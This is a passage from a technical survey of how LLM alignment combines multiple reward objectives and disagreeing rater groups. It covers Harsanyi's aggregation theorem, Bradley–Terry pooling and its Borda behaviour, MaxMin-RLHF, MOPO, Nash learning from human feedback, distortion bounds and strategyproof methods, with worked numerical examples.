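Tripling the scale of the safety reward has the same effect on the sum as tripling its weight, so the policy that maximizes the sum shifts toward safety. Under the worst-off rule, the policy shifts toward helpfulness instead, because helpfulness is now the lower reward. Rescaling a reward doesn't change which policy maximizes Nash welfare, just as it doesn't change which single response has the highest product of scores. But Nash welfare requires a meaningful zero, such as the disagreement point in bargaining.

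*Policy Aggregation* (2024) strongly favors methods whose results stay the same under both kinds of change. None of the three rules in the table meets this condition. A lexicographic order does, and so does a floor if the developer converts it to the new scale.

### Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument that a group's preferences must take the form of a weighted sum. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes his theorem as the usual technical justification for aggregating people's preferences in alignment. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, restates it for reinforcement learning. Its objects are *lotteries*, which yield outcomes with known probabilities, as a randomized policy does. There are three premises:

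1. Each individual's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The individual must rank lotteries consistently. Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, must not reverse a preference between them (*independence*). And no lottery may be so good or bad that a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else (*continuity*).
2. The group's preferences satisfy the same axioms.
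3. If every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group (*Pareto indifference*).

By the first two premises, the individuals and the group each rank lotteries by the average of some utility function. By the third, two lotteries with the same individual averages V have the same value for the group, so the group's value is a function F(V). Now mix two lotteries half and half. The mixture's individual averages lie halfway between those of its parts, and so does the group's value. The same holds for every other proportion, and the only functions with this property are

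F(V) = c + w₁V₁ + … + wₙVₙ

The premises do not guarantee that the weights are positive. Pitis deliberately leaves this open so that the group can oppose a sociopath's preferences when everyone else is indifferent. Guaranteeing positive weights requires a stronger premise, that the group prefers one lottery to another when someone prefers it and nobody objects.

Harsanyi's theorem is mathematically sound. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) points out a mistake in his original proof, but several later proofs repair it. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that when a group violates the Pareto premise only slightly, its preferences are still close to a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

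A nonlinear rule must therefore break a premise, and which one depends on whether the developer applies it to average rewards or to each response. The worst-off rule breaks independence when applied to averages, because it assigns zero to both A and D but 0.5 to a coin toss between them. A nonlinear rule applied to each response breaks Pareto indifference, and the policy it selects can be worse for everyone. Suppose the model can produce only A, D and E. The average product is 0.16 for always answering E and zero for the coin toss between A and D, so the product rule selects E, even though the toss averages (0.5, 0.5) and dominates it.

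The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* warns that any alternative to a weighted sum can lead an AI to a choice that is bad for everyone. The warning holds for the average of the product, but Nash welfare of the averages always selects an undominated policy when the averages are positive. However, scoring averages leads to inconsistent choices over time. If the coin selects A and the developer applies the worst-off rule again, A scores zero and another toss scores 0.5, so the developer would toss again.

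### Objections to the premises

Diamond's 1967 objection is about fairness. When two people have an equal claim to something only one can have, many think a coin toss is better than simply giving it to one of them, but an equally weighted sum treats the two options as equally good. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, explain that egalitarians then face a choice between equal prospects before the toss and equal results after it, because these goals can conflict.

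The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. Multiplying a person's utility function by ten doesn't change their preferences, so the premises don't separate a large weight from a large scale. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) concludes that equal weights have no justification unless the scale of utility has independent meaning. The economist Amartya Sen made the related objection that von Neumann–Morgenstern utility describes how a person chooses among gambles and need not measure how well off they are, so a sum of such utilities may not be a sum of well-being.

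Applied work usually assumes a scale for comparing different people's utilities. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, cite Harsanyi to justify training language models toward average utility. In their model, everyone's choices contain the same amount of random noise. One unit of utility is then the difference at which a person picks the better of two options 73% of the time. That unit counts equally for everyone, so someone who chooses erratically appears to care less about which option they get.

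Mongin and Pivato emphasize another problem more, which is that the theorem requires everyone to accept the same probabilities. Suppose a safe policy gives each of two groups a reward of 0.6. A risky policy gives the first group 1 and the second 0 if a new law passes, and the reverse if it doesn't. The first group thinks the law has an 80% chance of passing and the second thinks 20%, so each expects 0.8 and both prefer the risky policy. But whatever the true probability, the risky policy's rewards add up to 1 and the safe policy's to 1.2. Pitis suggests evaluating everyone's preferences with a single set of probabilities, such as the AI's own. This overrides what people say they want whenever their beliefs differ from the AI's.

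### Why one reward can't replace a welfare function

Standard training maximizes the average of a single reward for each response or step. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), Skalse and Abate prove that such a reward can reproduce a ranking of policies by several objectives only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of those objectives. It can't reproduce the worst-off rule, for example, because any single reward scores the coin toss halfway between A and D, so the toss can't beat both. Nor can it reproduce lexicographic orders, floors or counts of the floors a policy meets, except in degenerate cases such as a floor that every policy meets.

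Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly, not just to have the right optimum. If only the optimum mattered, the problem would be easy, because every deterministic policy is optimal under some reward. They chose the stricter standard because training rarely finds the exact optimum, so the ranking of suboptimal policies matters.

The usual step-by-step algorithms also fail. Luo and Pappas explain that these algorithms require a policy's value to be a sum over steps, and a nonlinear function of the totals is not such a sum. For a language model, the best answer to one prompt then depends on its answers to the others. With a floor on average safety, the model can give A on the drain-cleaner prompt if its other answers are safe enough.

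For long tasks, even a weighted sum can fail if the objectives discount the future differently. Pitis describes an agent that values both play, which matters mostly today, and work, whose value lasts. Playing once and then working forever is worth 3.20, always working is worth 3.00, and always playing is worth 1.00. The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow on. But it faces the same choice each day, so it always plays, which is the worst of the three plans. A reward that depends on what the agent has already done can avoid this.

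The optimum may also need randomization. Luo and Pappas prove that for K rewards and any strictly increasing welfare function, the best policy is a mixture of at most K undominated deterministic policies. A strictly increasing function reaches its maximum on the frontier, whose faces have at most K − 1 dimensions. Any point on a d-dimensional face is a mixture of at most d + 1 of its corners, so two policies are enough for two rewards. In the drain-cleaner example, the worst-off rule requires mixing two policies, so one user in 11 gets the fully unsafe answer.

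### Solving a series of weighted sums

Near a policy's current averages, a smooth welfare function behaves like a weighted sum of those averages, with the function's slopes as weights. For a p-mean, the slopes are proportional to Vᵢᵖ⁻¹. An algorithm can therefore measure the averages, compute the weights, find a good policy for that weighted sum, mix it into the existing policy and repeat.

The worst-off rule needs more care because its gradient is nonzero only for the lowest reward. If each round puts all the weight on whichever reward is lower, training always returns A or D, and the average rewards settle near (0.5, 0.5). Choosing each policy by the average of the weights so far fixes this. The average weight on helpfulness then approaches 7/11, where A and C tie, and the mixture of all the policies approaches the correct mixture.

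For a floor on safety, the algorithm maximizes

helpfulness + λ · (safety − floor)

It raises λ when safety is below the floor and lowers λ when safety is above it. In the example, A is best for λ below 4/7 and C is best for λ between 4/7 and 2, so training can jump back and forth between A and C as λ crosses 4/7. Agnihotri (2025) warns in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* that such methods often oscillate or fail to meet their constraints.

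A KL penalty helps because each λ then has only one best policy. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the best policy at a λ of about 0.755 meets the 0.5 floor exactly. It gives A a probability of 16.5%, B 21.5% and C 59.7%. Updates can still overshoot, but *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) offers an update rule under which the final policy converges, so the developer doesn't have to average policies from many rounds.

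### Projection Optimization

In *Projection Optimization*, Xiong and Singh (2025) apply the repeated-sum idea to p-means with adjustable weights on the objectives. They choose a required welfare level c and define the target set as all reward vectors whose p-mean is at least c. The algorithm searches for the policy whose average rewards, each minus the KL penalty, are closest to this set. If c is the highest level any policy can reach, the closest policy also maximizes welfare.

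In each round, the algorithm finds the best policy for the current weights and adds its reward vector to a running average. It then finds the point in the target set nearest to that average, and the direction from the average to that point gives the next weights. In the drain-cleaner example, with the worst-off rule, c = 7/11 and no KL penalty, the first round uses equal weights and returns C. C's helpfulness is too low, so the second round puts all the weight on helpfulness and returns A. The average safety is now too low, and the third round returns D. After three rounds the average is (0.53, 0.57), and the fourth round, with weights of 0.60 and 0.40, returns C again.

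The experiments used Llama-2-7B and reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. Xiong and Singh trained one model for each reward. They then approximated the best policy for any weights, without further training, by multiplying these models' output probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight. They ran seven rounds and estimated the reward vector from 100 samples in each round. The table gives the distance to the target set for harmlessness and helpfulness, with p = 0.5 and c = 0.5, where lower is better.

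| Weight on harmlessness | Projection | Fixed weights, combined outputs | Fixed weights, averaged parameters | Training on the p-mean of each response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.229 | 0.808 | 0.971 | 0.555 |
| 0.3 | 0.051 | 0.079 | 0.666 | 1.459 |
| 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.103 | 0.078 | 1.314 |
| 0.7 | 0.067 | 0.800 | 0.707 | 1.004 |
| 0.9 | 0.184 | 1.137 | 1.153 | 1.526 |

For harmlessness and humour, projection did about as well as combined outputs with fixed weights in three of five settings and clearly better in two. Each round's policy still comes from a weighted sum, so the improvement comes from finding better weights, and a search over fixed weights might have found them too. The last column is a weak comparison because that method optimized the p-mean of each response, while the test scored averages. It also replaced negative rewards with zero, which removes the training signal for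 the worst responses.

Xiong and Singh also compared their method with MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the lowest reward, and report that theirs did better. Their method had higher rewards for both harmlessness and helpfulness, at (0.034, 0.497) against (−0.135, 0.393). But for harmlessness and humour, the rewards were (1.097, 1.297) against (1.530, 1.146), so MaxMin-RLHF had the higher minimum.

The framework extends to several groups, each with its own p, c and weights, by aiming for the overlap of their target sets. Projection came closer to this overlap than a variant of MaxMin-RLHF in seven of ten tests with two groups. The theoretical bound on the error from stopping early shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so the guarantee is weak after seven rounds.

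### Preference optimization with floors

Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (MOPO), maximize one main objective while keeping the others at or above set minimums. They use human comparisons directly, without reward models. A policy's score on an objective is the probability that people prefer its response to one from a fixed comparison policy. This puts all objectives on the same scale from 0 to 1, but a response that people find slightly better counts as much as one they find much better.

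Let p(y) be the chance that response y wins on the main objective and qₖ(y) the chance that it wins on secondary objective k. For given prices λₖ on the floors, the solution is the best KL-penalized policy for the weighted sum

p(y) + Σ λₖqₖ(y)

In each round, MOPO makes a deliberately low estimate of the secondary scores, because a finite dataset could make a policy seem to meet a floor that it misses. MOPO raises λₖ if the estimate is below the floor and lowers it otherwise. The model then learns to imitate the responses in the dataset, emphasizing those with a high weighted sum.

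In practice, Agnihotri and colleagues don't know which floors are attainable, so at regular intervals they make a recent policy the new reference policy and reset each floor to a fraction of that policy's score. This avoids impossible constraints, but the floors are no longer fixed. If the fraction is 0.9 and the policy scores 0.60 on harmlessness, the next floor is 0.54. If the policy used for the following reset scores only 0.54, the floor drops to 0.486. A developer with a firm safety requirement would have to keep that floor fixed.

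Agnihotri and colleagues first tested MOPO on three possible responses with known preferences. When one response was best on both objectives, the policy converged to it, and when the objectives conflicted on the pairs, it stayed close to the reference policy. They then trained phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on human comparisons of assistant responses and scored it with three reward models:

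| Method | Helpfulness | Humour | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for helpfulness only | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| Trained for humour only | −0.81 | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| Trained for harmlessness only | −0.79 | −0.92 | 0.42 |
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Hypervolume maximization | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Multi-objective DPO | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
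| DPO on pairs where objectives agree | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.05 |

DPO (direct preference optimization) trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. Rewards-in-Context puts the desired rewards in the prompt. MOPO dominated the last three methods in the table but not Rewards-in-Context, which scored slightly higher on harmlessness. A developer who required a harmlessness score of at least 0.19 would have to choose Rewards-in-Context or the model trained for harmlessness alone.

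## Aggregating the judgements of rater groups

A welfare function over rater groups requires a separate average reward for each group. Developers who fit one reward model to everyone's comparisons never obtain these averages, and the fitting formula, rather than a choice by the developers, determines how the raters' disagreements are resolved.

### Pooling comparisons into one reward model

The usual formula is the *Bradley–Terry model* from 1952. It assumes that a rater prefers response y to response y′ with probability

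P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′))

with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) as before. The likelihood of a dataset is the product of these probabilities over all comparisons. Training minimizes its negative logarithm:

L(r) = Σ log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(preferred)))

Suppose raters compare B, the detailed drain-cleaner answer, with C, the careful one. A 70% majority always chooses B and a 30% minority always chooses C. If d = r(B) − r(C), the average loss is −0.7 log σ(d) − 0.3 log σ(−d). This is lowest when σ(d) = 0.7, so d = log(7/3), about 0.85. The calculation uses only the vote shares, so the fitted reward is the same whether the minority finds C slightly better or finds B alarming because they have small children at home.

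Real raters are less consistent, and their inconsistency gives a little information about how strongly they feel. As before, let one unit of utility be the difference at which a person picks the better option 73% of the time. If the majority prefers B by 1 unit and the minority prefers C by 3, B wins 52.6% of comparisons and d is 0.10, although B's average utility is 0.2 units lower than C's. If the minority prefers C by 10 units, B's average utility is 2.3 units lower, but B still wins 51.2% of comparisons and d is still positive, at 0.05. Aouad and colleagues use a similar case to show that pooling can reduce a population's utility by an arbitrarily large amount.

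Aouad and colleagues also show that when rewards are linear in a response's features and the feature differences follow a normal distribution, the pooled reward points in the same direction as a weighted average of the raters' own rewards. Each rater's weight is the average variance of their choices. That variance is 0.24 for someone who picks one side 60% of the time and 0.01 for someone who picks it 99% of the time. Under these assumptions, a rater's weight eventually falls in inverse proportion to the strength of their preferences, so their total influence levels off but doesn't vanish. Aouad and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they conclude that pooling ignores the people who care most.

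Pooling ignores how strongly raters feel, which can be defended because most elections do the same. But training doesn't preserve the vote shares either. If the reference policy gives B and C equal probability, then with d = log(7/3) and a KL penalty of β = 1, the trained model gives B 70% of the time. At β = 0.1 the odds become (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1, and the minority almost never gets its preferred answer.

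### More than two responses

With more responses, the fitted reward no longer has to follow the majority. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, consider a reward model that can give each response any score and data that cover every pair. At the minimum of the loss, the following two averages are equal for every response y:

average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over opponents z = average share of raters who prefer y to z

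The left side rises with r(y), so the response with the higher average share gets the higher reward. This average share is called the *Borda score*, after an 18th-century voting rule.

Suppose 70% of raters rank B first, then C, then the refusal D, and the other 30% rank C first, then D, then B. Since 70% prefer B to each of the others, B's total is 1.4. C is preferred to B by 30% and to D by everyone, for a total of 1.3, so B gets the highest reward. Adding a reworded copy of the refusal raises B's total to 2.1 and C's to 2.3, so C gets the highest reward, although no rater has changed their mind and 70% still rank B first. Halpern and colleagues consider this sensitivity especially relevant to language models, which often produce many versions of the same answer.

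It is debatable whether Borda's departure from majority rule is a fault. Borda favours broadly acceptable responses, which its critics call bland. Many developers avoid Borda, perhaps unintentionally, by taking a majority vote on each pair of responses before fitting the reward. According to Halpern and colleagues, this ranks responses by how many pairwise contests they win, a method known as the Copeland rule. B then stays first however many refusals the dataset contains, but a 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous one.

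### Ranking against a unanimous preference

A real reward model can't give every response an arbitrary score, because it has to compute scores from features that responses share. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest such case, which they call *linear social choice*. Each response has a known list of features, and every rater's reward is a weighted sum of them, as is the fitted reward. They ask whether the fitted reward meets two conditions:

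- *Pareto optimality*: if every rater prefers one response to another, it gets the higher reward.
- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and a linear reward can produce it, the fitted reward produces it.

They prove that fitting a reward with the Bradley–Terry loss, or with a broad class of other convex losses, can violate both. The table adapts their counterexample to a 70% majority and a 30% minority. The majority's reward is the sum of the two features, and the minority's is the negative of the first feature.

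| Response | Features | Majority's reward | Minority's reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 1.15 |
| Q | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.58 |
| R | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R′ | (−0.001, 0.002) | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.0006 |

When only P, Q and R are compared, the two groups rank them in opposite orders, so every pair splits 70 to 30. By symmetry, the best fit puts Q halfway between P and R. With weights θ₁ and θ₂ on the features, P leads Q by θ₁ and Q leads R by θ₁ + θ₂. These gaps are equal only if θ₂ is zero, and minimizing the loss gives weights of about (0.58, 0).

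If we add a near-copy of each response, each original comparison occurs four times, so the best weights barely change. The copy of R is R′, which both groups prefer to R because of its second feature. The fitted reward gives that feature almost no weight and ranks R′ below R. Changing the weights to correct this would reduce the loss on R and R′ only slightly, because they are nearly identical, and would increase the loss on the disputed pairs by more.

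The error does little harm here, since a reward gap of 0.0006 hardly affects training. The theorem shows only that fitting offers no guarantee, and Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical. Unanimity is also rare among many raters, so *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) applies the model to a few written principles, such as helpfulness and low toxicity, treating each as a voter. A violation then means that a response can earn a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less toxic.

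### More flexible models and more even data

Bradley–Terry fitting satisfies Pareto optimality if the reward model can score every response separately and the data cover all pairs equally. Polynomial rewards are more flexible than linear ones, but Hollender and Kraiczy prove that polynomials of any fixed degree can still violate Pareto optimality, even with three voters and two features. Their counterexample for degree k uses k(k + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. They prove a similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded parameters, and conjecture that it extends to transformers.

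Changing the data works better, but only under strict conditions. The abstract of an earlier version of *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, for ICLR 2026, stated that data covering the feature space uniformly restore the guarantees in the limit. The full version of November 2026 proves a narrower result, which is Pareto optimality for linear rewards when the differences between compared responses have equal length and point in all directions equally often. If the lengths differ, the guarantee can fail even when the directions are uniform.

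The proof uses the symmetry of such even data, which makes a voter's loss depend only on the length of the fitted weight vector and its angle to the voter's own. If the fitted weights reversed a preference that all voters share, some tilt toward that preference would bring them closer to every voter's own weights and reduce every voter's loss, so the original weights would not be the best fit.

Developers can equalize the lengths by rescaling each comparison. Covering directions evenly is harder, and may require reweighting the data or collecting more. Majority consistency fails even when the data meet both conditions, although Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is desirable in this setting. With two groups, it would make the reward jump from one group's preferences to the other's as a group's share passed 50%, but many developers would prefer a gradual change.

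Some methods impose the conditions directly. Ge and colleagues fill a ranking from the top. For each position, they consider the responses that a linear reward can place there without reversing a unanimous preference, and choose the one with the most pairwise wins. This satisfies both conditions if every rater's ranking comes from a linear reward. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) drops that assumption and adds a correction to each response's reward, keeping the total correction as small as possible. The corrections don't carry over to new responses, so a second version also penalizes the linear part for each pair it gets wrong. On real comparisons from the Machine Deliberation dataset, the linear part violated unanimous and majority preferences 16% less often in total than a linear Bradley–Terry reward. The gain is modest, but the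 result shows that violations also occur outside constructed examples.

### One reward per group

The remedies so far still produce one reward for everyone. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, argue that no single reward can represent groups that differ enough. They compare φ, the parameters of the pooled reward, with φᵤ, the parameters that fit group u alone, and prove that

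‖φ − φᵤ‖ ≥ ε(1 − ηᵤ) / 4D

where ηᵤ is the group's share of the data, D limits the size of the features, and ε measures how much more the group's choices differ from a comparison group's than anyone else's do. With a 70/30 split, the minimum mismatch is 7/3 times as large for the minority as for the majority. A second theorem turns this mismatch into a minimum loss of reward for the group, compared with a policy trained for it alone.

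Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but part of the loss comes from using a single policy. If one group wants B and the other wants C, any policy will leave at least one of them dissatisfied, however many reward models the developer trains. Training a separate reward model for each group does let the developer choose how to divide the loss between them.

MaxMin-RLHF starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices. It refits each model to its assigned raters and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. It then trains the policy, and each update improves the KL-penalized reward of the group whose reward is currently lowest.

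In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the preference data favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and fairly short. Chakraborty and colleagues then used a larger model, Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating two groups of raters. The grouping procedure assigned every rater to the correct group after four rounds. The table gives the reward model's accuracy on each group's comparisons, and how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answers over the original model's.

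| Training, with ratio of first group to second | Reward accuracy, first group | Reward accuracy, second group | Win rate, first group | Win rate, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| One reward, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| One reward, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF, 1:1 | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

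Once the second group was outnumbered two to one, the pooled reward predicted its choices worse than chance. The first row is the fairest comparison for MaxMin-RLHF, because both were trained on groups of equal size. MaxMin-RLHF beat that row by 1.5 points for one group and 8 for the other. On two further pairs of groups, it led by 0.8 to 3 points. With only 50 test prompts, these leads could easily be due to chance.

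A common objection to the worst-off rule is that it ignores group size, so a tiny group that is hard to please can determine the policy. Defenders can reply that the rule is meant to protect small groups. A more technical problem is that Chakraborty and colleagues compare the groups' rewards directly, although separately fitted rewards have no common zero. If one group's scores all happened to be 5 higher, training would probably stop serving that group, because it would no longer appear worst off.

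Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, avoid this by measuring each person's welfare relative to a model that chooses at random between the available options, so that zero means the same thing for everyone. A developer can then maximize average welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group. The worst-off rule is a special case of this approach.

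### Multi-party training

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, first circulated in March 2024) makes a similar proposal. The method assumes that the developer already knows which group each rater belongs to. It learns a reward for each group and then maximizes utilitarian welfare (the weighted sum), Nash welfare or egalitarian welfare (the worst-off rule).

The motivating example has two equal groups of raters and three responses. One group gives the responses rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other gives them 0, 0.5 and 1. The raters split evenly on every pair of responses, so a pooled reward scores all three equally, and chance may decide which one training favours. With separate rewards, maximising either Nash or egalitarian welfare selects the middle response, which gives each group 0.5.

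All three responses in the example have the same total reward, though, so a utilitarian loses nothing by pooling. A coin toss between the two extreme responses gives each group an average reward of 0.5, the same as the middle response, so Nash welfare computed on average rewards doesn't favour the middle response over the toss.

Some preferences can't be represented by any reward function. If a third of raters rank three responses B, C, D, another third C, D, B and the rest D, B, C, then two thirds prefer B to C, two thirds prefer C to D, and two thirds prefer D to B. For such cases, Zhong and colleagues look for a policy that no other policy beats in a vote on average. In this example, that policy gives each response a third of the time.

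### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF) applies the same idea to language models, without fitting a reward. It treats training as a game between two policies. Each policy gives a response, and its payoff is the share of raters who prefer its response minus the share who prefer its opponent's. The goal is an equilibrium in which neither policy can raise its payoff by changing, and a limit on KL divergence keeps both close to the reference policy.

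In the earlier example with B, C and D, 70% of raters prefer B to each alternative, so without the KL limit the equilibrium policy always gives B. Reworded refusals don't change this result, though they do change the Borda ranking. But the minority never gets its preferred answer, however strongly it feels.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare the methods by their *distortion*, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case over populations. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person picks the better of two responses with probability σ(s × difference), where s measures how sharply people distinguish between them. These are the bounds for large s and unlimited data:

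| Method | Distortion without KL limit | Distortion with KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | at least about s, at most of order s² | grows at least exponentially in s |
| NLHF | about s/2 | about s/2 |
| Any method, one comparison per person | at least about s/2 | at least about s/2 |

Even the best method loses utility, because different populations can produce the same data. In the earlier example, B won 51.2% of comparisons when 70% of raters preferred it by 1 unit and 30% preferred C by 10. B would win the same share if everyone preferred it by 0.05 units. Average utility favours C in the first population and B in the second, but no method can distinguish the two populations from one anonymous comparison per person. At s = 5, people choose the option they prefer 99.3% of the time when the difference in utility is as large as possible. The exact bound is then 2.53, so no method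 can guarantee more than about 39% of the best average utility.

With a KL limit, standard RLHF does even worse if the two compared responses are not sampled independently, because its distortion can then be arbitrarily large even for a fixed s. These are worst-case results, and Gölz and colleagues don't show that typical populations come close to them. Distortion also measures only average utility, so a method with low distortion can still give a minority no utility.

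### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues try to recover average utility from pooled comparisons by assuming that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. Two responses with the same average utility then each win half of the votes, and raising one response's average raises its share, so the majority prefers the response with the higher average utility. Their *sign estimator* chooses the reward that agrees with as many comparisons as possible and ignores the size of the reward differences.

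The 70/30 example violates the assumption, because a few people strongly prefer one option and nobody prefers the other as strongly. B wins more than half of the comparisons, so the sign estimator ranks B higher, just as Bradley–Terry fitting does. The sign estimator therefore doesn't solve the problem that Aouad and colleagues use to motivate it.

The estimator still did better in their simulations, which used AI models of real survey respondents and didn't enforce symmetry. The angle between the fitted reward and the true average fell from 63° to 41°, and the share of pairs ranked against the true average fell from 12% to 8%. The estimator requires only a change of loss function, with no record of who made each comparison. But without symmetry, it too can reverse a unanimous preference. When the data cover all pairs, it chooses the linear ranking with the fewest disagreements with individual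 raters, and Ge and colleagues show that this rule fails Pareto optimality.

### Finding the groups

Using a separate reward for each group requires deciding how to group the raters. Known categories such as country or age are easy to record, but people in the same category may disagree about the responses that matter. Grouping raters by their choices, as MaxMin-RLHF does, avoids this problem but needs enough comparisons from each person. Suppose two groups' reward models disagree on certain pairs, and raters follow their own group's model on those pairs 70% of the time. With one such comparison per rater, the procedure puts 30% of raters in the wrong group. This falls to 16% with 5 comparisons and 5% with 15. InstructGPT's team of about 40 contractors could supply that many, but a public survey with one question per person couldn't.

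The developer also chooses the number of groups. With only two reward models, a third group of raters has to join whichever of the other two it resembles more, and the worst-off rule then applies to the merged group's average. No reward model reflects the judgements of people the developer never recruits. Zhong and colleagues take the groups and their weights as given. Halpern and colleagues list the step from sampled raters to the wider population among the generalizations a preference model must make.

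### Small groups and noisy rewards

A reward fitted to few comparisons is unreliable. If a group's true preference between two options is 70 to 30, the difference in reward is 0.85, and the standard error of its estimate is about 0.07 after 1,000 comparisons and 0.40 after 30. Zhong and colleagues reduce this error by assuming that all groups' rewards combine the same few underlying factors. They estimate the factors from all groups' data together, so a small group's data are needed only to estimate how much that group values each factor.

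They handle the remaining uncertainty with *pessimism*, which scores a policy by the lowest welfare consistent with the data. This keeps training from exploiting responses that seem good only because few people rated them. Combined with the worst-off rule, however, it can prioritize the wrong group. Suppose a large group's estimated reward is 0.50 ± 0.05 and a small group's is 0.60 ± 0.30. The pessimistic values are 0.45 and 0.30, so training focuses on raising the small group's reward, even though that group's estimated reward is already higher.

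### Whom to ask next

Collecting more comparisons from poorly represented people addresses the noise at its source. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, published in October, consider a developer who lets an AI model predict most people's preferences and can afford human labels for only some comparisons. They score how well the training labels represent each person as U, which is 1 minus the average squared error of the labels. The priority of a question to that person is approximately

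expected reduction in error × w × (U + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

The weight w is higher for people in a group that the developer wants to favour, and a lower ρ gives more priority to people whose preferences the labels represent badly. In the main experiments, the favoured group had double weight and ρ was −5. If one person has U = 0.6 and another has U = 0.8, the first gets 2.7 times the priority for the same expected reduction in error. This is enough to outweigh the double weight if the second person is in the favoured group.

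Training on AI labels alone predicted people's preferences less well, on average, than training on correct labels throughout. With human labels for 20% of comparisons, the trained policies closed 75% to 86% of that average gap. The people were synthetic personas and the "human" labels came from the dataset, so the result still needs testing with real raters.

The method can also overlook people whose preferences all the models mispredict in the same way. Correct labels aren't available in advance, so Ding and colleagues estimate the error of one model's predictions by comparing them with those of three other models. If all four predict with probability 0.9 that a person prefers a response, the estimated squared error is 0.09, but the true error is 0.81 if the person prefers the other response. That person appears well represented, so the method is unlikely to ask them.

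### Raters who misreport

All of these methods assume that raters answer honestly. Suppose three raters want a model to give caution a weight of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, and the developer uses the average, 0.4. If the third rater reports 1.6 instead, the average becomes 0.7, the weight that rater wants. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences under MaxMin-RLHF and under the pessimistic utilitarian method of Zhong and colleagues. In the worst case, a single dishonest rater can eliminate almost all of the achievable welfare under the pessimistic method.

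Preventing manipulation completely also limits the welfare a method can guarantee. A method is *strategyproof* if no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with k raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best average welfare, or 2.5% for 40 raters. Their proof uses a classic result about voting, which says that such a method must either follow one fixed rater or always choose between the same two options.

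Using the median partly solves this problem. In the example it is 0.3, and the third rater can't raise it by exaggerating. Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate each rater's reward weights separately, take the median of each weight across raters, and choose a policy pessimistically. The incentive to misreport shrinks as each rater supplies more comparisons, and with more raters and data the policy's average welfare approaches the maximum. The guarantee requires that the policy can adjust the average of each feature independently. If the features are helpfulness and safety, the drain-cleaner example doesn't meet this condition, because no policy scores 1 on both.

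Wojtowicz and colleagues study rules that are fully strategyproof when the developer knows the linear preferences people report. One rule holds a separate vote on each choice the model will face and counts only which option each person prefers, so exaggeration has no effect. Another picks a person at random and follows that person's preferences throughout. With k people and rewards that are never negative, the random rule achieves at least 1/k of the best average welfare, since each person has a 1/k chance of getting their favourite policy. With the 70% majority and 30% minority, it gives B 70% of the time and C 30%, as pooled training does at β = 1.

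## Training models that cover the frontier

A developer who wants to offer every weighting of the rewards needs a policy for each one. Methods for obtaining these policies differ in how much training they share across weightings.

### One model per weight vector

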